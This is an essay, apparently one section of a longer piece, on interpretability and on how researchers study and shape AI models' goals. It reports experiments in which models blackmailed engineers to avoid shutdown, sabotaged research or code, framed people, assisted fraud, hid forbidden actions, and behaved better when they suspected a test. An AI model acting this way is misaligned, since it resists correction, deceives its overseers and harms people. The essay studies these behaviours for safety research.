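Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet calculate α reliably in advance for realistic networks. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues have made a start in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), for cases where the amount of data is the limit. They use two facts about a collection of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict given more of the preceding text. Their formula has no adjustable constants and closely matched the results when they trained models of two designs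 on two collections of text. This is an impressive success for general principles, but both facts are about language, so even this law depends on what the network learns from as well as how it learns.

Another law, which has a short explanation, concerns how sharply the loss curves during training. In experiments with three architectures, the curvature rose until it was close to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed there. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the network's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs, where s is the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, 2/η is 20. If the curvature is 15, the distance is multiplied by −0.5, so the network lands on the other side of the valley, half as far from the bottom, and soon settles. If the curvature is 25, it lands one and a half times as far away, and each jump is bigger than the last.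 Theorists explain that the curvature stops rising because these growing jumps push the network towards flatter regions, but they understand less well why it rises.

Neither law describes what a network believes. A loss of 2.05 is an average over a huge number of tokens, so two models could share it even if one had learned mostly from medical journals and the other from detective novels. Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They want a theory of "coarse aggregate statistics", and compare a theory of everything in a network to a map as large as the world. They liken *learning mechanics*, their name for the theory they want, to physics, and *mechanistic interpretability*, the search inside trained networks for the parts that produce their behaviour, to biology. They liken the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology, and place it furthest from their own work. They expect learning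 mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself.

Simon and colleagues think researchers will understand the parts of a network better once they know how training produces them, just as biologists understand an animal's organs better once they know how the organs evolved. But anatomists still had to dissect frogs to learn what was inside them, and researchers will similarly have to look inside the network.

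### What a list of active concepts leaves out

Suppose researchers look inside a language model and find that its concepts of killing and of humans are both active. As Chalmers points out, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole sentence is not enough either, because a model that represents the outbreak of a war may believe that a war has started, want one to start, or just be supposing that one has. These states lead to very different actions. Chalmers therefore thinks that we need to know a system's *propositional attitudes*, such as its beliefs, its desires and the probabilities it assigns. This is Lewis's problem of interpreting Karl, except that the interpreter starts from facts about a computation instead of a body.

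Chalmers proposes that researchers build a *thought log*, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might begin with the goal of winning the game. Next would come the judgement, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A better log would also record which attitudes were the reasons for others. No log could be complete, because one belief brings infinitely many others with it. Anyone who believes that it is raining also believes, for example, that it is raining or Paris is in Peru. The log would have to be limited to the attitudes that are active at the time, or to the most important ones.

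To write a thought log, researchers need a theory of which internal states count as which attitudes. Philosophers have suggested two kinds of clue: what activates a state (information) and what the state causes (use). If something in a network becomes active whenever a picture contains a cat, and amplifying it makes the network talk about cats, it probably represents cats.

Chalmers reviews four tools by this standard. *Causal tracing* relies on use. In one experiment, researchers gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They scrambled its activity for the tower's name until it stopped giving this answer, then restored the original activity one part at a time to find which parts brought "Paris" back. When they changed the network at the place they found, it answered "Rome" and even advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when they asked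 the altered model for a tower in Rome, it did not name the Eiffel Tower, though someone who really believed the tower was in Rome would have.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one kind of fact from a network's activity. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then used probes to read from its activity which squares held black tiles and which held white. When they altered the activity so that a black tile read as white, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is strong evidence that the network keeps a model of the board, because its activity contains the board's state and the network uses that information to choose moves. But to train the probes, the researchers had to know the true state of the board and decide in advance what to look for.

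A *sparse autoencoder* finds patterns in a network's activity that nobody specified in advance. It describes that activity using a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic's researchers used one with 34 million units on a version of Claude, and just under half of the units seemed to have a meaning people could understand. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Another was active when Claude was being sycophantic. Chalmers notes that such a unit may not stand for a concept, because someone can flatter without thinking about flattery.

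The last tool is the model's own written reasoning, which comes in whole sentences and sometimes mentions goals. But it leaves a lot out and is often inaccurate about why the model did something. The other three tools mostly recover concepts and beliefs, and Chalmers doubts that they extend to goals in any obvious way. He expects thought logging to take decades.

Since then, researchers have moved a little closer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One describes a pattern of activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. Such unstated beliefs, put into sentences,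 would belong in a thought log. The training rewards descriptions that are useful to the second copy, which does not guarantee that they are true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Other recent tools still recover concepts. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved Jacobian lens, which shows the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The improved lens can find the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but if it shows the concept of war, that concept could still be part of either a fear or a plan.

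### Less than a full account

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once hoped for a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. He no longer sees a way to get one. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the project "probably dead". Nanda says in the interview he has become a convert to probes, which he calls simple and boring but effective.

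In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now work directly on problems that matter for safety and measure their progress on tasks that stand in for those problems.

In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour. The model showed signs of knowing that it was being tested, so the researchers found a pattern of activity that accompanied this awareness and subtracted it. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's proposal, the rate of misbehaviour then rose from a suspicious 0 per cent to a more believable 8 per cent.

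To make this discovery, the researchers needed to know one of Claude's assumptions, that the situation was a test, and what Claude did without it. They did not need a theory of the whole network or a list of everything Claude believed. This supports the view that priors matter, although one prior was enough here, as it was for the vet with the dog.

The review broadly favours the new approach, but notes that a task standing in for a safety problem may stop resembling it, and that the proposal does not explain how anyone would notice. For example, researchers might keep getting better at removing a model's suspicion of artificial-looking tests while the model learned to recognise realistic ones. Someone with a fuller account of the model would be more likely to anticipate this.

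Anthropic's team has made a similar change, which Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim to fully understand how networks work by breaking them down into parts. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so people who read only what it writes may miss more. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a particular model was "thinking" when it did such a thing, which they cannot learn from a scaling law.

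Neither team has shown that a complete account of a network is impossible. Both teams have problems to solve this year, and a complete account would probably come too late to help with them.

### Changing a model's values

Developers can't yet observe a model's goals directly, but they can change its training and see how its behaviour changes. Kutasov and colleagues did this to find out why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. They came to think the cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than some part of the training accidentally encouraging blackmail, which they had also considered. The safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, whereas in the tests the model had tools and acted on its own. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations like these, a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training about how AI systems behave, much of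 which comes from science fiction.

This expectation would be one of the model's priors. In a small experiment that supports this idea, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if safety training had taught it how Claude behaves but not how AIs in general behave.

The main experiments compared several kinds of further training for Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often the model then misbehaved in three fictional situations, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

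| What the model trained on | Tokens of training text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI behaves well in every example in the second row, yet the examples helped only slightly. To get examples with better reasoning, the researchers told Claude to think carefully about rules and honesty while it wrote them, then deleted that instruction before training. Training on the advice worked as well as training on a set of examples 28 times larger, although in the advice a person faced the dilemma and Claude only said what it thought. It also led to better behaviour on a much broader audit, whereas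 training on situations like the tests did little to improve behaviour elsewhere.

In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. The network, the learning rule and the people's questions were the same in both cases. Someone who knew all three but had not read the answers could not have predicted which model was more likely to blackmail an engineer.

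Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching values earlier, by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI characters before training it on conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the two kinds of training worked better together. So the effect of later training depends partly on what the model has already learned about its own character.

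These results favour the view that we need to know a mind's priors and goals, and they also suggest that its goals may be fairly compressible. If a model's values were thousands of separate habits, advice about a copyright dispute should have had no effect on blackmail. A supporter of general principles could reply that we still need a theory of learning to explain why reasons carry over to new situations when examples do not. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no complete explanation.

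Values don't always carry over this well, and three fictional situations cannot represent everything a model might do. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Even after the constitution training, models gave different answers depending on whether researchers asked what Claude thinks or "what do you think". In July 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

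### The model as an author

If a model trained on good advice becomes less likely to commit blackmail, it may have learned what sort of character it is playing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. Pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, because predicting a novel or an argument on a web forum requires working out what the people in it believe and want. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this account, the way to predict an AI assistant's behavior is to ask what the Assistant is like, and each piece of training is evidence about that.

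The theory explains a strange experimental result. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This did not happen when they trained a model on the same code paired with requests for insecure code.

Bayes' rule shows why the requests could matter so much. Suppose the Assistant might be a good, careless or malicious programmer, and that in answer to an ordinary request the good one writes insecure code 1 per cent of the time, the careless one 20 per cent and the malicious one 90 per cent.

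| Character | Probability at first | After one insecure answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good programmer | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Careless programmer | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Malicious programmer | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

After two answers, the malicious character is the most likely, and malicious characters in fiction and on the internet do other bad things too. But if the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, all three programmers would write it, so the code doesn't change the probability that the Assistant is any one of them.

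If Marks and colleagues are right, understanding an assistant takes both a principle and a lot of content. The principle is something like Bayes' rule, and the content is everything the network has learned about what kinds of people there are. Since it learned this mostly from human writing, people may be able to predict an assistant partly by imagining themselves in its place, as Gordon thinks we do with one another. This would have been hard to predict from the architecture, which is very unlike a brain.

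A theory of this kind can easily explain behavior after the fact, because the theorist can choose a character who would have behaved that way. It is more convincing when it passes a test it could have failed. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin's replies. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it responded in German. It could not have learned to do this by imitating Pangolin's replies.

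Characters also make it harder to find out what goals a model has. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, about not revealing its secret goal, and had the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. That is a stock example from discussions of dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that training gave Claude any such goal. The network was probably completing the sentence with the kind of secret goal an AI in a story would have. If a thought log listed making paperclips as a goal, researchers would still need to check whether the model acts on it when it has the chance.

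Marks and colleagues do not know how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. The network may simply simulate the Assistant and have no goals of its own, in which case the Assistant's goals are the only ones to find. Or it may be more like an actor, playing the Assistant for its own reasons. Someone could then understand the Assistant completely and still not know the network's goals.

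### Failures without a goal

All these ways of studying a model's goals assume that it has some when it misbehaves. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this assumption by asking whether models fail in the same way each time. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have high bias and low variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance the model's *incoherence*. Here is how three models might answer a question 30 times if the correct answer is A, with the error measured in squares.

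| Answers A, B, C, D | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 30, 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 12, 0, 18, 0 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 12, 6, 6, 6 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The last two models are right equally often, but one has a favourite mistake and the other makes whichever mistake comes up.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The models' failures were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty could have been the cause, since hard questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, although about as accurate.

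Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as inconsistent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a curve. As they made these networks larger, variance came to account for most of the error. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget or averaging several of its attempts made errors more consistent.

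Hägele and colleagues expect that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, a list of goals will not explain many of their failures. But the prediction goes well beyond what the experiments showed. Someone who badly wants to pass an exam will still guess at random when they don't know the answer, so varied mistakes on science questions may come from a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of goals. On open-ended questions about safety, they measured how much the wording and content of the answers varied. By that measure, Romeo would look incoherent if he climbed the wall one night and bribed the gatekeeper the next, even though his goal was the same both nights.

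The programming tasks are a better test because the researchers scored them only by which checks the finished code passed. But failing to repair a program is different from trying to do harm, so the blackmail experiments are more relevant. Before any further training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of its attempts, so it was neither consistently scheming nor reliably honest. When models blackmailed, they often gave a reason, such as that they could not keep serving their purpose if they were shut down. A goal can explain why a model would blackmail someone, but not why it did so in one attempt and not in the next.
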